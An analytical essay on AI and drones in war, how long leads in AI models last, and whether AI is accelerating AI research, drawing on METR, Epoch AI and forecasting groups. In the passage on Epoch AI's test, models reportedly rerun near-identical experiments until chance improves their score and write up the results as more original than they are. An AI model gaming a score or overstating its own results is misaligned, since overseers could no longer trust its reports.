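AI has spread along with the drones. Both Russia and Ukraine use it to keep a drone on target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. A 2025 study for CSIS reported that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That year Ukrainian officials also said they had found an American-designed Nvidia computer, suitable for running AI, in a Russian version of the Shahed, despite export controls.

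Scharre (2026) concludes that the United States won't have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons, and that smaller states and armed groups can now threaten much stronger opponents. That seems right for cheap drones, which use parts anyone can buy. The conclusion is less certain for the most advanced drones, which Gilli and Gilli argue are as hard to copy as other complex weapons. A swarm that has to work with satellites, aircraft and warning systems would also require the kind of reorganisation that has kept most navies from mastering aircraft carriers.

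Even with cheap drones, matching a rival's output is harder than copying its designs. By 2025 Russia was making thousands of Shahed-type drones a month. Both Russia and Ukraine rely heavily on China for the motors, batteries and other parts in their small drones, and China makes most of the world's supply of these parts.

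## How long have leads in AI lasted?

Leads in AI models are often shorter than Russia's lead in fibre-guided drones, which it kept to itself for less than a year. Recent estimates put the best followers two to nine months behind. The range is wide partly because people measure different things.

### Turning test scores into months

Most estimates of a lead are retrospective. A researcher takes the follower's best model, notes its score on a set of tests, and finds the first day on which a leading model scored at least as well. The gap is the time between that day and the day the follower's model reached its score.

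Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this for open-weight models and closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September. The gap still depends on when one stops the clock:

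| Counting from 1 September to | Gap |
|---|---|
| 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model | 52 days |
| 4 November, when anyone could download it | 64 days |
| 3 December, when Raschka did the calculation | 93 days |

The gap between leader and follower grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. The follower's lag at each of its releases is therefore a safer measure of the trend.

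Gaps in points are even less stable. In October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) put Kimi three points behind the best closed model, 55 to 58, on a separate Artificial Analysis index. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 or 12 points behind.

The measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were four to six months behind on nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so public scores probably understate the gap. The private tests may also cover harder skills.

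Open models have been an average of four months behind the frontier since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index of ability. They may lag further in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that gap at four to seven months as of July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

None of these figures directly compares China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo is an American open-weight model, and it was 177 days behind the best closed models on Raschka's measure. Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency that Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, but he doesn't explain how he got that figure. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) gives about six months as the usual estimate among Western experts. Since Kimi is Chinese, China can't have been more than about three months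 behind on Raschka's index in December, so Wang and the other experts must be measuring something else.

### Unreleased models and compute

Leads may be longer if unreleased models are counted. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, seven months later. If a leader held back its models for seven months and a follower for only one, a three-month gap between their releases would mean a nine-month gap between when they finished training.

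The gap in compute is longer. If America has seven times China's compute, as Wang estimates, and has been tripling its stock every year, China now has what America had about 21 months ago. This gap leads to a gap in models only if Chinese developers can't make up for it by copying, using chips more efficiently, or concentrating them on a few models. So far they have made up for most of it. Wang expects that to get harder, because the compute gap is still widening and he thinks Chinese chips are at least ten years from competing with the best American ones.

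### OpenAI's bet on scale

OpenAI's early lead came from betting that much bigger models would be much better. In January 2020 its researchers published measurements of how a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as training compute *C* grows:

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Training a model with ten times the compute cuts its loss by about 11%. This pattern held over a wide range of sizes, so OpenAI could use small models to forecast a large model's loss before training it, though not what a model with a lower loss would be able to do.

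GPT-3 followed in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. Huawei and its partners had a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters by April 2021, and several other companies had matched GPT-3's size by the end of that year. In 2022, within two years of GPT-3's release, DeepMind improved on OpenAI's approach by showing that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text used to train them. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters, learned from more than four times as much text as GPT-3, and beat much larger models.

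OpenAI then gained a different kind of lead by releasing a chatbot to the public before Google did. It trained its models to follow instructions, using people's ratings of their answers, and released one with a simple chat interface as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its launch. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

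No public model clearly matched GPT-4 for about a year, until Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March. Some of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they took part of OpenAI's knowledge with them when they left.

OpenAI's lead in users outlasted its lead in technology. The company reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, almost three years after the launch. Its lead in revenue looks less secure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold.

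Building GPT-3 was a good bet given what OpenAI knew, because the company could test the idea on a small scale and spend more only as the results held up. ChatGPT's success owed more to luck. OpenAI launched it as a free "research preview", and the response surprised its staff.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Raschka's figure for R1, 130 days, is the time between those dates. DeepSeek compared R1 with the full version of o1, which had been out for 46 days when R1 was released. But OpenAI had already announced o3, the next model in the series, in December.

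DeepSeek started with V3, an ordinary language model it had just finished. It gave the model problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check, and the training strengthened whatever reasoning led to correct answers. OpenAI had not published its method and kept o1's full reasoning hidden, but it had shown that the approach worked, so DeepSeek knew where to focus its effort.

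R1 became famous for being cheap. The final training run for V3 used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming it could rent each chip for $2 an hour, and later put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000. DeepSeek said the V3 figure left out earlier research and experiments. If the final run made up about a tenth of DeepSeek's research spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, V3 would have cost around $56 million to develop.

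DeepSeek also needed chips to experiment on. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted their sale in October 2022. The H800, one of Nvidia's slower chips for China, stayed legal to sell there until October 2023. By the time OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, DeepSeek had a trained team and thousands of chips it could no longer buy legally.

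R1 is therefore a poor example of a follower succeeding without investing first. High-Flyer built computing capacity years ahead, partly for trading, and DeepSeek used it to follow quickly once somebody else had done it first. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was.

### The gap since 2023

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, gives the best-known account of the trend. It uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In May 2023 the top American model led the top Chinese one by more than 300 points. By March 2026 the lead was 39 points, or 2.7%, and Stanford concluded that China had "nearly erased" it (Rogelberg 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*).

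Arena scores work like chess ratings. A model that leads by *d* points should win a share of comparisons equal to

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 300-point lead wins about 85% of the time, and one with a 39-point lead wins about 56%, so the gap did shrink a great deal. The 2.7% figure isn't meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would lower it without changing how often each model wins.

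Arena has other weaknesses. Voters mostly ask everyday questions, which many models now answer well, and they may prefer a pleasant style to a correct answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tried 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4, which let it pick one that voters liked. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up. Models with similar average scores on easy questions can still differ greatly on the work that customers pay most for.

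The Index's comparison also ends in March 2026, too early to include Claude Fable 5, which does not appear in the scores in Raschka's chart until June. Tunguz (2026) describes open and closed models performing about equally on Arena for nearly a year after R1, until the closed models moved ahead with GPT-5.2 and Fable 5.

Raschka's lags at release don't show a steady trend in either direction:

| Open-weight model | Year | Days behind at release |
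|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 2026 | 175 |

A single release can greatly change the gap between open and closed models. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap at almost ten months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the narrowest gap around the release of R1, a month later. The two used different tests, but their results probably differ mainly because V3 was an ordinary language model, while R1 was a reasoning model that DeepSeek built to compete with OpenAI's o1.

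Leads in AI are hard to measure with a single test, because the tests that defined the frontier in 2023 can't separate today's best models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore divides the period since Llama 2's release that year into eras. For most of that period, the best open models have been between two and ten months behind the leaders. Followers have repeatedly come close, but they have not taken the lead and kept it.

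### Is AI speeding up its own development?

All those gaps come from a time when people did most of the research. In Sytsma's model for RAND, a technology lead grows by itself if better AI, by speeding up AI research, widens the gap faster than copying closes it. The most direct evidence on this comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and looking at internal data.

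METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

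Outsiders can't check most of this and have to trust METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is a sensible precaution for a company trying to keep a lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models show that the pace of progress has increased. He accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. A single jump would add a few months to the leader's lead once, whereas a faster pace would keep adding to it.

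### What a doubling would require

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and more computing power, but faster research directly improves only the methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.

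Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra roughly estimates that researchers must now be working about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12.

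Cotra's figure is very large. If AI didn't speed up a fifth of a researcher's work, such as choosing ideas and checking results, the researcher could work at most five times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. For the figure to be right, AI must be helping with judgement as well as programming. If it isn't, either the speed-up is smaller than METR thinks, or more of it comes from compute or human ideas.

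### Forecasts that moved by more than a year

In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

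| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that fit a speed-up of 1.7 today | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on recent data from one company. If METR has misread what is happening at Anthropic, several of these dates would shift together. Other forecasters also expect advanced AI soon, though some expect it later than these dates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

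Such forecasts have changed quickly, which is a problem for anyone who has to plan around them. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's most bullish forecaster, moved his date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their forecasts in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), when Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. By November he thought it likely in 2027. An American data centre on the grid takes 30 months to open, so one ordered in August to be ready for 2029 would, on the new forecast, open more than a year late.

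### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI directly tested whether AI can do research by itself, and the models did poorly (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI picked a recent training method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that improved training as much. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

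On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results sound more original than they were. A human researcher would have had to check everything, which would take up some of the time that AI saves.

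Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it had probably seen the human method during training. It searched the code it was given for the method's name and built its answer on a partial copy. We therefore can't learn much from its score about whether it can invent, but we can learn something about how well it carries out ideas, because it fell short of the original result even when it knew the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method, but gave up after several failed experiments.

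Epoch AI's result and METR's can both be right, because Epoch AI asked models to invent something without human help, while METR looked at a company full of skilled people who use AI, including models that nobody outside the company has, for programming, running experiments and much else. AI that can't yet replace a researcher could still make one much faster. But the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 will come true only if AI gets much better at inventing things without human help within about a year.

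A single task with two models is also weak evidence. Epoch AI calls recent progress exceptionally fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's review of public models. They add that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Repeating the test every few months, each time with a method too new for the models to have seen, would be more informative than any single result.

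### How a widening lead would look

Faster research widens a lead only if followers don't speed up too. When a leader speeds up, backward-looking measures such as Raschka's understate its lead. Suppose the leader and the follower each make 12 steps of progress a year, with the follower four steps behind, and the leader then doubles its pace. A year later the follower is 16 steps behind, so at its own pace it needs 16 months to reach the leader's present level. Raschka's method would give a gap of only eight months, because the leader was at the follower's present level eight months ago.

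Even so, if Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025 and followers carried on as before, the measured gap should have grown by several months by now. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open models at three months, and its figure for 2026 is four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. Perhaps followers sped up as well, by using AI in their own research or by copying faster. METR's estimate may also be too high, or the extra progress may be in models that Anthropic hasn't released.

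If the lead were really widening, several of the followers' best models in a row would be further behind in time when released, on private tests as well as public ones. The first sign might be a growing gap between the models companies used internally and the ones they sold. Regular outside checks like METR's could detect that gap, provided the companies allowed the results to be published.

Revenue growth could also widen a lead. Todd argues that higher revenue pays for more compute, which leads to better models and more revenue. By his figures, the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. If that continued and Chinese companies couldn't match it, the gap in compute would widen. But Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI through the same growth, so even strong feedback wouldn't necessarily keep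 the same company in front.
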